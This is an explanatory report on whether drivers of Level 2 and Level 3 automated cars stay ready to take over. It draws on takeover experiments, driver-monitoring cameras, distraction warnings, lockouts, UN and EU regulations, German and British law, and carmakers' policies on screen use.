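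The review by Jarosch and colleagues describes several direct comparisons between visual tasks and listening or spoken ones. In one, by Marberger and colleagues, drivers playing Tetris on a fixed tablet first looked at the road about 2 seconds later than drivers listening to an audiobook, though they did not touch the wheel or switch off the automation significantly later. In another, by Gold and colleagues, drivers responded about half a second more slowly when doing a demanding visual task than when doing a demanding spoken one. If a spoken quiz keeps a driver as alert as a quiz on a display, the spoken one is better for readiness. It is less certain that a spoken quiz would keep a driver alert for two hours, since listening to an audiobook can also make people fall asleep.

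### Why a benefit at Level 3 does not carry over to Level 2

At Level 3, the price of staying alert with a film is a short delay when the request comes, but at Level 2 it is the driver's watch on the road for as long as the film plays. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The video-watchers on the test track of Yang and colleagues looked at the road about once every 37 seconds. Suppose a Level 2 driver did the same, at regular intervals, and a stopped car came into view 12 seconds before impact, as in San Antonio. The chance that a look at the road would fall within those 12 seconds is:

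12 ÷ 37 = 0.32

In about two-thirds of cases, the driver would not look up before the crash. In half of the remaining cases, the driver would look up less than 6 seconds before it.

The idea that a driver's capacity shrinks because supervising is easy is also weaker at Level 2, where Vasta and Biondi found no overall difference in mental workload from manual driving. Drivers may still get bored on longer or emptier drives than those in most of Vasta and Biondi's studies, and a conversation might then do more good than harm. Hwang and colleagues found that drivers reacted more slowly when answering messages by voice, but this doesn't settle the question because the emergencies came before boredom could have set in.

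### The long drive that would decide it

If the claim is right, drivers with no task should take over best early in a drive, but occupied drivers should do better after two hours. An experiment could test this at Level 3 by randomly assigning drivers to a film on a fixed screen, a podcast or no task, with a takeover after either 10 minutes or two hours. Each driver should face only one takeover, because a takeover wakes people up and gives them practice. Drivers with no task should be free to look wherever they like, rather than being given a dull task on a tablet.

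The groups would have to be larger than usual. Takeover times after the crash in the 25-minute experiment had a standard deviation of about 1.6 seconds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.62 seconds at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need this many people in each group:

2 × 7.84 × (1.6 ÷ 0.62)² ≈ 105

Six groups would therefore require about 630 people, and comparing collisions would require many more. The researchers should time each stage of the takeover and record eyelid closure before the request. The analysis should include everyone who fell asleep, since these are the drivers whom activity is supposed to help.

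A Level 2 version would use the same three activities but present a hazard without a takeover request. If the podcast group did better than the no-task group after two hours, drivers would have a good reason to listen to something while supervising. At Level 3, the film group would have to do better than both the podcast and no-task groups before readiness became a reason to use the screen.

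## Whether warnings, lockouts and cameras can restore readiness

The case for letting drivers use screens at Level 3, for example to watch films, depends on having a reliable way to return their attention to driving. So does the stronger claim that a camera can keep a Level 2 driver attentive. Warnings, lockouts and cameras do bring drivers' eyes and hands back to driving, and they work best when the car can predict a minute ahead that the driver will have to take over. There is much less evidence that they restore the driver's understanding of the traffic or prevent crashes in an emergency.

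### Putting the request where the driver will notice it

A visual request fails if the driver is looking somewhere else. Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, tested how much the request's position matters. In a simulator, 29 drivers searched for a shape or typed city names on a tablet while the car drove itself. When the car met an obstacle such as a crash or roadworks, an icon appeared either in the driver's line of sight to the road, as on a head-up display, or on a second tablet 30 centimetres to the right of the steering wheel, which stood in for a dashboard display. The driver had 7 seconds to press a button.

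| | Head-up display | Dashboard display |
|---|---|---|
| Average response, when the driver responded | 2,593 ms | 2,779 ms |
| Missed requests | 3 of 116 | 15 of 116 |

The missed requests matter more than the difference in average response times. At 100 km/h, a car travels only about 5 metres in the 186 milliseconds between the two averages, but a driver who misses the request does nothing. When Gomaa and colleagues counted each miss as a 7,000-millisecond response, the difference grew to 618 milliseconds and became statistically significant.

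Most of the misses came from drivers who were absorbed in the task. Gomaa and colleagues sorted the drivers by their eye movements into two groups, which overlapped considerably. The 15 drivers who looked more at the task and less at the road accounted for 14 of the 18 misses, and 12 of those 14 were on the dashboard display. The other 14 drivers responded equally fast to both displays.

Drivers took 2,839 milliseconds to respond when typing city names and missed 11 requests. When searching for shapes, they took 2,528 milliseconds and missed 7. The effect of the task on response time was not significant (p = 0.06), but with only 29 drivers and a result so close to the usual threshold, the experiment is weak evidence that the task makes no difference.

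The head-up display also helped only on the slower city roads, and drivers responded slightly later with it on faster country roads. The paper's abstract recommends dashboard displays for hazards in "low-complexity environments", which seems to conflict with this result, because the experiment classed the city roads as low-complexity.

The drivers weren't looking at either display, because their task was on a separate tablet. A fairer test of the idea would show the takeover request on the screen playing the film. The request should also make a sound, since sound sped up takeovers considerably in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues.

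### Feeling the road through the seat

A takeover request gives drivers little information about what they will see when they look up. In *Buzz Buzz*, a doctoral thesis at Rice University, Pandey (2021) tried to keep drivers informed throughout the automated drive with vibrations, which leave their eyes and ears free for a game or a film. Drivers are also unlikely to mistake vibrations alone for a takeover request, because those requests usually engage several senses at once.

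Pandey first tested which vibration patterns people could tell apart. In the main experiment, drivers played the mobile game *Fruit Ninja* in a simulated Level 4 car, and some of them felt vibrations that signalled different road and traffic situations. These drivers answered more questions about the traffic correctly than drivers without the vibrations, and they looked up less often. They did not find the vibrations disruptive, and they scored no worse in the game.

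This is encouraging for Level 3, but nobody had to take over, so the experiment can't show whether better answers lead to better driving. At Level 2, looking up less often would be a drawback, because drivers must still watch the road. The vibrations can signal only what the car has detected, so they would not have warned of the stopped Honda in San Antonio.

### Switching the task off

UN rules for Level 3 already require the car to suspend its built-in displays when it requests a takeover, but the experimental support for this is weak. Wandtner tested a lockout in the experiment in which 30 drivers reproduced sentences aloud or on a tablet. For half of them, the task stopped when the car requested a takeover, and the tablet displayed the request instead. The other half could continue the task.

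After the visual tasks, drivers with the lockout put their hands on the wheel significantly sooner than drivers without it. But they did not brake significantly sooner, and only braking could prevent a crash. Six of the 15 drivers with the lockout had at least one collision, compared with five of the 15 without it. The faster return to the wheel may not be due to the lockout either, since a message on the tablet might have had the same effect with the task still running.

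The benefit was small partly because most drivers without a lockout stopped the handheld task on their own once they saw the emergency. A lockout can help only those who would otherwise have continued. It also doesn't speed up the next step, working out what is happening on the road. Wandtner cites an experiment by Melcher and colleagues (2015), with a less urgent situation, in which the lockout brought no measurable benefit but more than two thirds of the drivers felt safer. That could be a drawback if drivers who feel safer check the road less.

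Drivers in the experiment rated their acceptance of a lockout at 13.9 out of 15. But they were giving up sentences a researcher had assigned, and might be less willing to give up the last minutes of a football match. Another simulator study, by Jung and colleagues (2017), linked a lockout to a reduced sense of autonomy and reactance, the urge to resist a restriction.

Drivers might respond to a lockout by switching to a phone, but these experiments can't show whether they do, because the researchers supplied both the task and the device. Wandtner notes that a car cannot lock a book or an unconnected device, and left the lockout out of the final experiment partly for that reason. To test for switching, researchers would have to let people bring their own phones and record what they pick up over several weeks, with and without a lockout. The kind of lockout probably matters, since drivers have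 less reason to reach for a phone when a film is interrupted for a few seconds during a takeover than when they can never watch one on the built-in screen.

### A minute's notice

Wandtner's final experiment gave drivers time to stop typing on their own before a takeover. Thirty-six people travelled at 120 km/h in a simulated Level 3 car, and the central display showed any takeover the car could foresee over the next five kilometres. One group of 12 had only this preview. For the other two groups, the car also announced the takeover aloud 60 seconds ahead and gave the reason, such as an accident. In one of these groups, drivers who were still typing 30 seconds later heard it again.

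The differences were clearest when drivers were typing on a handheld tablet and broken-down cars blocked the lane:

| What the driver received | Still typing when the takeover request was due |
|---|---|
| Preview only | About 40% |
| Preview and one announcement | 1 of 12 |
| Preview and a repeated announcement if needed | None |

Half of the drivers who heard the announcement stopped typing within 15 seconds. Drivers needed the second announcement six times across the two types of foreseeable takeover, and each time they stopped typing at once and took over. An experimenter watched for continued typing and triggered the second announcement. A real car would need a camera to do this.

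This is the best evidence that an interface can restore readiness, at least by getting drivers to stop a task in good time. It fits the finding that many drivers want to finish a text before they drive, because a minute is enough to finish one. But the car needs information about the obstacle a minute ahead, from a map or other vehicles, so the method can't help with a crash that has just happened over the next hill.

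In one sudden emergency, if drivers in the third group were typing when the broken-down cars appeared, the car braked automatically as well as requesting a takeover. Most of the 12 took over quickly, but four were very slow. Three of the four looked up, put their hands on the wheel and let the car finish braking. The fourth glanced up once and went back to typing. None of the four was harmed, but if owners learn that the car will brake anyway, some may treat the takeover request as optional.

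### Fitting the time budget to the driver

Another approach is to give slower drivers more time. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition in Conditionally Automated Driving*, propose a simple formula:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre after the driver begins to act. It is 6.35 seconds when the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds when the predicted takeover time is longer.

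Take a driver watching a video on the central screen. The formula needs a predicted takeover time, and the model by Zhang and colleagues gives 3.43 seconds for a visual task on a fixed screen when the takeover is not urgent. The time budget is then:

3.43 + 5.30 = 8.73 seconds

At 100 km/h, the car covers 243 metres in that time, so it must recognise the problem at least that far ahead. If its sensors detect an obstacle at 150 metres, the driver gets 5.4 seconds, regardless of the formula's recommended time.

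| Driver | Predicted takeover time | Buffer | Time budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to respond | 2.90 s | 6.35 s | 9.25 s |
| Watching video on a fixed screen | 3.43 s | 5.30 s | 8.73 s |
| Watching video on a handheld device | 4.32 s | 5.30 s | 9.62 s |

The formula has an awkward flaw, which is that the video-watcher gets less time than the quicker driver. The buffer drops by more than a second when the prediction passes 3 seconds, and only drivers with a predicted time above 4.05 seconds get as much as someone predicted to take exactly 3. Liang and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the time budgets that drivers said they wanted:

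preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14

This gives the video-watcher 9.09 seconds and avoids the jump.

The two buffers come from the same simulator experiment as the results on situation awareness and spare capacity. The time budget for taking over was always 7 seconds. After each takeover, drivers moved a slider to show how much more or less time they would have liked, and the buffers are medians calculated from these answers. They measure how much time felt comfortable, which isn't necessarily the time needed to prevent a crash.

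Liang and colleagues also report that drivers performed best with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds left after they responded. But the budget was fixed at 7 seconds, so only drivers who responded within 2 seconds had that much time left. The comparison is therefore between quick and slow drivers, who may well differ in skill, and it can't show that a slow driver would do better with a longer budget.

The formula predicted the drivers' preferred time budgets with a 13% smaller average error than a fixed budget of 7 seconds. Most drivers wanted more than 7 seconds, so a fixed budget of 9 seconds would have been a better comparison and might have been as accurate as the formula. None of the drivers experienced an adaptive budget.

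Wandtner's third experiment provides more direct evidence that extra time helps. In it, 14 drivers had either 6 or 8 seconds before a collision. They began to brake equally soon in both cases, but their hardest braking averaged 7.6 metres per second squared with 6 seconds and 5.6 with 8. The gentler braking would give a driver behind more time to react.

The formula also depends on an accurate prediction. Suppose the car predicts 3.43 seconds for the video-watcher, who in fact takes 8. Only 0.73 seconds remain, less than the one second that Liang and colleagues consider the minimum for a stable takeover. Slow responses like this are rare but matter most, and a budget based on the expected time barely allows for them. Liang's dissertation, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2026), limits the method to takeovers that the car can foresee, such as the end of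 a motorway zone, roadworks or severe weather. An emergency leaves no spare time to give the driver, so the car needs its own fallback.

### How a camera decides that a driver is inattentive

A driver monitoring system finds the driver's face and estimates which way the head and eyes are pointing. It then extends a line in that direction until it meets the windscreen, a mirror, the central screen or another part of the cabin. Gomaa and colleagues did this with an ordinary camera above the steering wheel that took 30 pictures a second. They had to calibrate it by asking each participant to look at known points, and they lost one participant's data because of reflections from glasses.

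The system must then use the driver's gaze directions to judge whether the driver is paying attention. It can time each look away from the road or combine several looks. A review for the European Commission describes two measures that combine looks. One is the percentage of a minute that the driver spends looking within 8 degrees of the road's centre, which is about 7 metres to either side at a distance of 50 metres. The other is the total time with eyes off the road, for which one study set the limit at 2 seconds in any 6-second period.

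Timing each look separately can miss distraction that adding up several looks would detect. None of the San Antonio driver's final looks at the screen reached 2 seconds, so a limit of 2 seconds per look would not have triggered a warning. The 2-in-6 rule would have triggered one at least 2.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 87 metres away. But a careful driver who checks two mirrors and the speedometer before changing lanes might also exceed 2 seconds in 6.

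Eyelids are mainly useful for detecting drowsiness. A common measure is the percentage of a minute during which the lids cover at least 80% of the pupils, which separates slow closures from ordinary blinks. A driver whose lids are this far closed for 9 seconds in a minute scores 15%.

Neither signal shows what the driver is thinking about. A driver who watches the road while planning a difficult conversation appears attentive on camera. A camera would also have given the wrong reading for the mentally strained drivers in Shen and colleagues' touchscreen experiment, and for the drivers in Victor and colleagues' study who crashed with their eyes on the obstacle.

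At Level 3, the camera is instead used to judge whether a driver who is watching a film would respond to a takeover request. It can rule out an empty seat or closed eyes. It can also detect that the driver is holding a phone, which is a reason for the car to request the takeover earlier.

### The European distraction warning

Since 7 July 2026, every new car sold in the European Union has needed a system that warns a distracted driver. The requirement applied to new types of vehicle from July 2024, according to TRL's *Technical support to assess upgrades necessary to advanced driver distraction warning systems* (2023). Shu's *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* (2026) reports that the requirement has made direct driver monitoring a standard safety technology in Europe. Other countries may follow. In March 2026, the contracting parties to the UN's vehicle rules adopted a regulation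 based on the European one by 35 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026).

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) set out when the car must warn. The trigger is a long look into a lower zone of the cabin, which starts 30 degrees below the driver's eye level:

| Speed | Longest look before a warning | Distance covered |
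|---|---|---|
| From 20 km/h | 6 s | 33 m at 20 km/h |
| From 50 km/h | 3.5 s | 49 m at 50 km/h, 126 m at 130 km/h |

The car may wait another 1.5 seconds if something about the driver, the vehicle or the surroundings hampers the system. The warning must include a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration, and it may intensify until the driver looks up.

Whether the central screen counts depends on where it is. At 70 centimetres ahead of the driver's eyes, the zone begins this far below eye level:

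70 × tan 30° = 40 centimetres

A driver reading a map at the top of a tall screen could be looking above that line. The zone also leaves out a 10-degree margin around the windscreen and windows, unless the carmaker chooses to include it. The ETSC had objected that the draft ignored the dashboard. The final text only partly meets this objection, by listing the infotainment display among the points that approval tests should cover, where possible within the lower zone.

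Another weakness is that short glances at the road can reset the timer. It has to ignore interruptions of up to 50 milliseconds, and carmakers may choose a longer tolerance. At the 50-millisecond minimum, each of the San Antonio driver's 0.4-second glances at the road would have reset it. The European limit might still have helped earlier in that drive, because Ford's system didn't issue a warning until the driver had looked away for 5 seconds.

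However, the warning may switch off when a Level 2 or Level 3 system with its own suitable monitoring is active. The Level 2 rules that Mütze criticises let drivers look away for up to five seconds, so a car could warn its driver after 3.5 seconds in manual driving but later when the automation is on. This seems the wrong way round, given that drivers look away more at Level 2.

The approval test is also fairly lenient. It requires only one test driver, who by default has no facial hair and wears no glasses, hat or mask. A system could pass and still work poorly for many of its owners. Detection of cognitive distraction is optional.

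### What drivers do with repeated alerts

A warning can bring the driver's eyes back to the road but may not keep them there. In San Antonio, the driver looked back at the screen despite two alerts in the last half-minute before the crash.

The month-long trial by IIHS and MIT suggests that other drivers share this habit. Tesla's Autopilot at the time mainly checked that drivers were moving the steering wheel, and its alerts escalated if they did not respond. The first reminders became more frequent over the month, when they should have become rarer if the alerts had taught people to stay attentive. Drivers seem to have learned how much inattention the system allowed. The trial had no comparison group that received no alerts, however, so it can't show how inattentive drivers would have become without them.

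A camera is harder to satisfy than a steering-wheel sensor because the driver has to look up, not just nudge the wheel. Stronger penalties, such as suspending the automation for the rest of the trip, may also help. The European warning has applied to all new cars only since July 2026, so crash records can hardly show its effect yet.

Alerts are themselves part of the interface load. At 60 mph, the rate in the Tesla trial works out at about 19 an hour, many of them while the driver already had a hand on the wheel. People who receive many unnecessary alerts tend to stop taking them seriously, which is known as alert fatigue. Even an accurate system can cause it, because dangerous glances are rare. Suppose that a driver looks away from the road 600 times an hour, that six of these looks are dangerous, and that the system catches 95% of the dangerous ones but also flags 2% of the others:

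correct alerts = 6 × 0.95 = 5.7 an hour

false alerts = 594 × 0.02 = 11.9 an hour

Two out of three alerts would be false. A less sensitive system would give fewer false alerts but miss more of the dangerous looks.

A visual alert can also draw the driver's eyes to the wrong place, as the takeover message did on the ring road in Gothenburg. The European rule allows a distraction warning to appear in the instrument display, which may lie in the zone where the driver's gaze triggers the warning. But it lets the car withhold the warning while another system is signalling imminent danger, so that the driver has one fewer alarm to interpret.

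Drivers who find the warnings tiresome can switch them off, but the system comes back on each time they start the car. If the switch is in a touchscreen menu and they forget to turn the warnings off until the car is moving, they have to look down at the screen to do it.

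## What laws and carmakers allow on the screen

Vehicle regulations and traffic law determine whether the person in the driver's seat may watch a film while the car drives itself. Vehicle regulations set out what the car must do before a manufacturer can sell it, and traffic law governs what that person may do. Both allow much more at Level 3 than at Level 2, which fits the evidence on takeovers. Governments have less consistent reasons for the finer distinctions, such as letting drivers use a built-in screen but not a phone.

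### What a Level 3 car must do

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties. Industry associations proposed another supplement in July 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). The proposal mainly concerns approval procedures and differences between countries' traffic rules.

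The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) leaves drivers' behaviour to national law, so it doesn't itself permit drivers to watch films. It requires non-driving functions on the car's own displays to stop as soon as the car requests a takeover or the automation switches off. The car must also check whether the driver is available, and must request a takeover if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt.

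Under the regulation, if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car may begin its fallback manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop, after ten seconds at the earliest. After a severe failure of the car or its automation, it may begin the manoeuvre at once. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve by itself. The regulation therefore doesn't guarantee the driver ten seconds, though people often describe it that way, as does the UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence from December 2025.

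When the car knows about an event in advance, such as its motorway exit, it must request the takeover early enough to stop before that point if nobody responds. Suppose it holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, normally the hardest braking it should aim for in this manoeuvre:

distance = 10 × speed + speed² ÷ (2 × 4)

With speed in metres per second, this gives 201 metres at 60 km/h and 524 metres at 130 km/h. A load falling off a lorry allows no such warning distance, so the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the load, however close it is. The regulation therefore best protects a driver watching a film when the car can predict the need for a takeover.

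Stopping the car is a reasonable response when drivers are very slow to take over, but it can create a new hazard. A car that can change lanes during the manoeuvre should head for the safest place available, perhaps the hard shoulder. Other cars may stop in their own lane with the hazard lights on, and the Ford in San Antonio hit a car that was stationary in a live lane.

The regulation also takes some account of the finding that drivers put their hands back on the wheel before they understand the traffic around them. Taking hold of the wheel after a request switches off the automation only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive. Drivers count as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors or turning their head towards the driving task. A driver can also take control by steering or braking firmly enough with a hand on the wheel. The check would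 catch someone who grabs the wheel while still watching a film, but it can't establish whether a driver who has looked up knows that the next lane is occupied.

Under another clause, meant to prevent mode confusion, a car whose Level 3 system switches off may not automatically enter a mode that keeps steering or controlling its speed. The driver must either drive or deliberately switch on Level 2.

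Later rules may drop the ten-second minimum. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The resulting regulation reached the Secretary-General on 28 July but is not yet in force, because countries have six months to object (United Nations, 2026). According to the UK government, the draft set no minimum period for a takeover and left carmakers to justify their own. This makes some sense, because a driver at 130 km/h on a busy motorway may need a different amount of warning from one in a traffic jam. But a carmaker could make a short period look safe by citing average takeover times, so regulators would need to ask for the slowest ones.

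### What a Level 2 car must do

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, has applied to Level 2 systems since September 2024. It requires carmakers to design these systems to avoid drivers taking on activities beyond those permitted in manual driving, because the driver must remain engaged. The rule therefore excludes films but allows drivers to change the radio station or follow a map.

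The car enforces engagement by tracking the driver's eyes and checking for hands on the wheel. The table shows the latest point at which the car must start each response under the original text if the driver keeps looking away at speeds above 10 km/h.

| Time looking away | Required response | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road | 181 m |
| 8 s | Intensify the request, with sound or vibration | 289 m |
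| 13 s | Tell the driver to take over the steering, or steering and speed | 469 m |
| 18 s | Start bringing the car to a safe stop | 650 m |

A carmaker may act sooner or skip a stage. The regulation counts looking at the dashboard or instrument panel as looking away, so it covers screen use better than the EU distraction warning, which can miss a driver reading the top of a tall screen.

The regulation's weak point is that a 200-millisecond glance at the road can be enough for the car to treat the driver as engaged again. All three of the San Antonio driver's last glances at the road could have qualified. Carmakers must have a strategy for repeated short looks away, but they can choose which one. For example, the car could require a longer look at the road before resetting the timer. Whether a car built to this regulation would have warned that driver in the last five seconds therefore depends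 on the strategy its maker chose.

Activities permitted because they are acceptable in manual driving may take up more of a driver's attention at Level 2, where drivers look away more. According to the regulation, people supervise less as a system improves, and driver monitoring cannot directly assess whether a driver is mentally engaged in driving.

Regulators have since widened what Level 2 systems may do. The latest amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) lists as adopted, let the car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. On motorways, the driver's hands can be off the wheel during these manoeuvres. In ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), Mütze repeats his objection that drivers remain responsible for what the car does. In *Freihändiges Fahren mit Fahrerassistenzsystemen (SAE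 Level 2)* (2025), ADAC, Germany's largest motoring association, sees limited benefit in hands-free Level 2 driving and warns of mode confusion.

Some governments were also uneasy, according to the record of a January meeting reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). Norway's representative welcomed the stronger driver monitoring but thought hands-off driving might bring Level 2 too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier rules before amending them again. The task force's chair replied that each set of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. That explains why the amendments came so quickly, but it doesn't answer China's question. The chair of the wider working party said the working party would welcome safety data from all delegations.

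China had reason to ask because it was developing its own national standard for these systems. Its industry ministry had published a draft mandatory standard for comment in September 2025.

### Germany's duty to stay ready

Since 2017, section 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act (text in Haufe's *§§ 1 - 6g*) has let Level 3 drivers turn their attention away from the traffic and the controls, provided they remain ready to notice what they need to and can take over at any time. They may watch a film under those conditions. They must resume control without delay when the car prompts them, or when circumstances make it obvious that the automation is operating outside its intended conditions. According to a 2026 Bundestag research paper, these provisions still govern Level 3 drivers.

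The second duty resembles SAE International's example of the burst tyre, but it is harder to apply to a driver watching a film. Whether the driver was ready may become clear only after a takeover has gone wrong, and a court would then have to infer from the outcome what the driver could have perceived.

According to another Bundestag paper, Level 2 driver assistance does not meet the conditions for turning away, so a driver who does so may still be acting negligently. The ordinary rule on electronic devices applies instead. Drivers may not hold the device, and unless they use it by voice, they may give it only a short glance suited to the road, traffic, visibility and weather. A Bundestag response to a petition quotes the official reasoning that even brief distraction can greatly delay reactions.

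The rule covers built-in screens as well as phones. In one case, a Tesla driver in Karlsruhe was adjusting the windscreen wiper interval on the touchscreen when the car left a straight road and hit several trees. According to Basic Thinking (2020), the local court fined him €200 and banned him from driving for a month. Teslamag reports that a higher court upheld the penalty.

The judgment is consistent with the rule's reasoning, since a long look at a wiper menu takes the driver's eyes off the road just as a long look at a message does. But it also holds the driver responsible for the carmaker's decision, because someone who needs to adjust the wipers in heavy rain has to use whatever control the car provides.

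Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of European cars, has put some of that pressure on carmakers. Since January 2026 its scoring has favoured physical controls for indicators, hazard lights, wipers, the horn and the emergency-call function. A carmaker can still put these functions on a touchscreen, but it loses points. Shen and colleagues' touchscreen experiment supports this policy, which makes sense for controls that drivers may need urgently and can learn to find by feel, but it would not have helped in San Antonio, where the driver was reading directions.

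### Britain's built-in screen

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a legal role, the "user-in-charge", for the person sitting in position to control an authorised self-driving car while it drives itself. With some exceptions, that person commits no offence through the way the car drives. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the law firm CMS says it expects the government to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

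Britain's *Highway Code* allows the driver of a self-driving car to "view content through the vehicle’s built-in infotainment apparatus" while the car is in control. The driver must stay awake, remain in the seat and be ready to take control. Drivers of cars with only assisted-driving features remain responsible for driving at all times.

Drivers still may not use a phone, and the government has given two different reasons. When it announced the rule in *Britain moves closer to a self-driving revolution* (2022), it said research showed that phones posed a greater risk of distraction. In the 2025 call for evidence, it said the built-in screen is acceptable because it switches off automatically when the car requests a takeover.

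The evidence on takeover times supports the first reason for a phone held in the driver's hand, but it doesn't show that a message is more absorbing on a phone than on the dashboard. The second reason describes the equipment correctly, but Wandtner's lockout didn't make drivers brake significantly sooner or crash less. The second reason still applies to a phone in a cradle, because the car can't be relied on to switch it off, but the evidence for the first doesn't, because the driver's hands are free.

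The government has not settled the question. It has asked whether to lift any existing bans for users-in-charge, what evidence shows that people can safely resume driving, and whether the law should set a minimum time for doing so, which might vary with the person or the situation. The Act already calls for a request to take over that anyone who might legally be the user-in-charge can perceive, with particular regard to disabled people, so a chime alone would not be enough for a deaf driver.

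The user-in-charge's protection from prosecution ends with the transition period. They then become responsible for the driving, even if they haven't taken the wheel. They are still protected if the car hands back control in a situation where careful and competent driving could not have avoided an offence. But a driver whose steering and mirror checks have not yet settled after watching a film may fall short of that standard. In some of the experiments, the effects lasted 15 seconds or more, so legal responsibility can return before the driver has fully recovered.

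The permission is still theoretical because the government's official list, *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022), had no entries as of May 2026. British drivers can't lawfully watch a film while using a Level 2 system, whatever the system's name suggests. From 7 January 2027, new regulations will restrict the marketing of driver assistance as self-driving, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

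### Carmakers at Level 3

Mercedes-Benz took much the same approach as BMW. Its Drive Pilot system worked at up to 60 km/h at first, and later at up to 95 km/h in Germany. The system unlocked applications on the central display that the car otherwise blocked while moving, so drivers could browse the internet or watch a film. Both carmakers tied entertainment to the automation level and showed it on a screen they could switch off.

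That arrangement closely follows the reasoning behind Regulation 157, but few drivers can now buy it, since both companies have dropped Level 3 from their revised flagship models. The withdrawal leaves little evidence from ordinary owners about whether people who watch films at Level 3 continue to take over safely after months of use, though it doesn't show that the screen policy was unsafe.

In October 2025, General Motors announced that it would offer "eyes-off" driving in 2028, starting with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ. Its existing Super Cruise system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. If the new system works as announced, the driver's duty will change even though the car may feel much the same. GM could help drivers notice the change by allowing entertainment on the screen only in eyes-off mode, as BMW and Mercedes did. A film stopping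 would then also serve as a signal to start watching the road.

The United States is not a party to the agreement behind the UN regulations, so General Motors would not have to follow Regulation 157 there. Federal guidance on screens is voluntary. NHTSA's 2013 guidelines recommend that carmakers limit the glances their screens require and block video and typed messages while the car is moving. States make most of the rules for drivers.

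### Tesla's games and text messages

Tesla's Passenger Play feature showed what a federal regulator can do without a binding rule on screens. Tesla allowed games on the central touchscreen only when the car was parked until December 2020, when some games began to work while it was moving. The screen displayed a message that the games were for passengers, and players had to press a button to confirm they were passengers, but a driver could press it too.

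In December 2021, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Passenger Play, which let passengers play games on the car's screen while it was moving. The inquiry covered about 580,000 cars. NHTSA was concerned that the games might distract the driver, who could see and reach the screen. Within days, Tesla told the agency that it would send out a software update to lock Passenger Play while the car was moving.

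A passenger can play safely, which was Tesla's defence of the feature as far as its on-screen message gave one, but the display was in the middle of the car, where the driver could watch the game without touching it. A screen visible only from the passenger seat would fit that defence better. The inquiry concerned distraction in general, so it did not estimate how many drivers played or determine whether any crashed as a result.

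Tesla has since moved towards tolerating phone use. At the company's annual meeting in November 2025, chief executive Elon Musk said Tesla was almost comfortable letting people text while using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but would look at the safety statistics first. A month later, an X user asked whether a new version of the software allowed texting. Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes."

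Musk can decide when the car warns a driver about using a phone, but he can't change the law. Nearly every American state bans texting while driving, and the person supervising a Level 2 system is still the driver. If the car gives no warning, a driver who is texting could believe it's legal.

The safety argument for allowing texting is also weak. Light traffic makes an emergency less likely, but traffic was also sparse before the San Antonio crash. Texting requires drivers to look at a phone and hold it, and at this level of automation the system may not issue a takeover request. Tesla formally says its systems require "fully attentive" drivers, which is hard to reconcile with letting them text.
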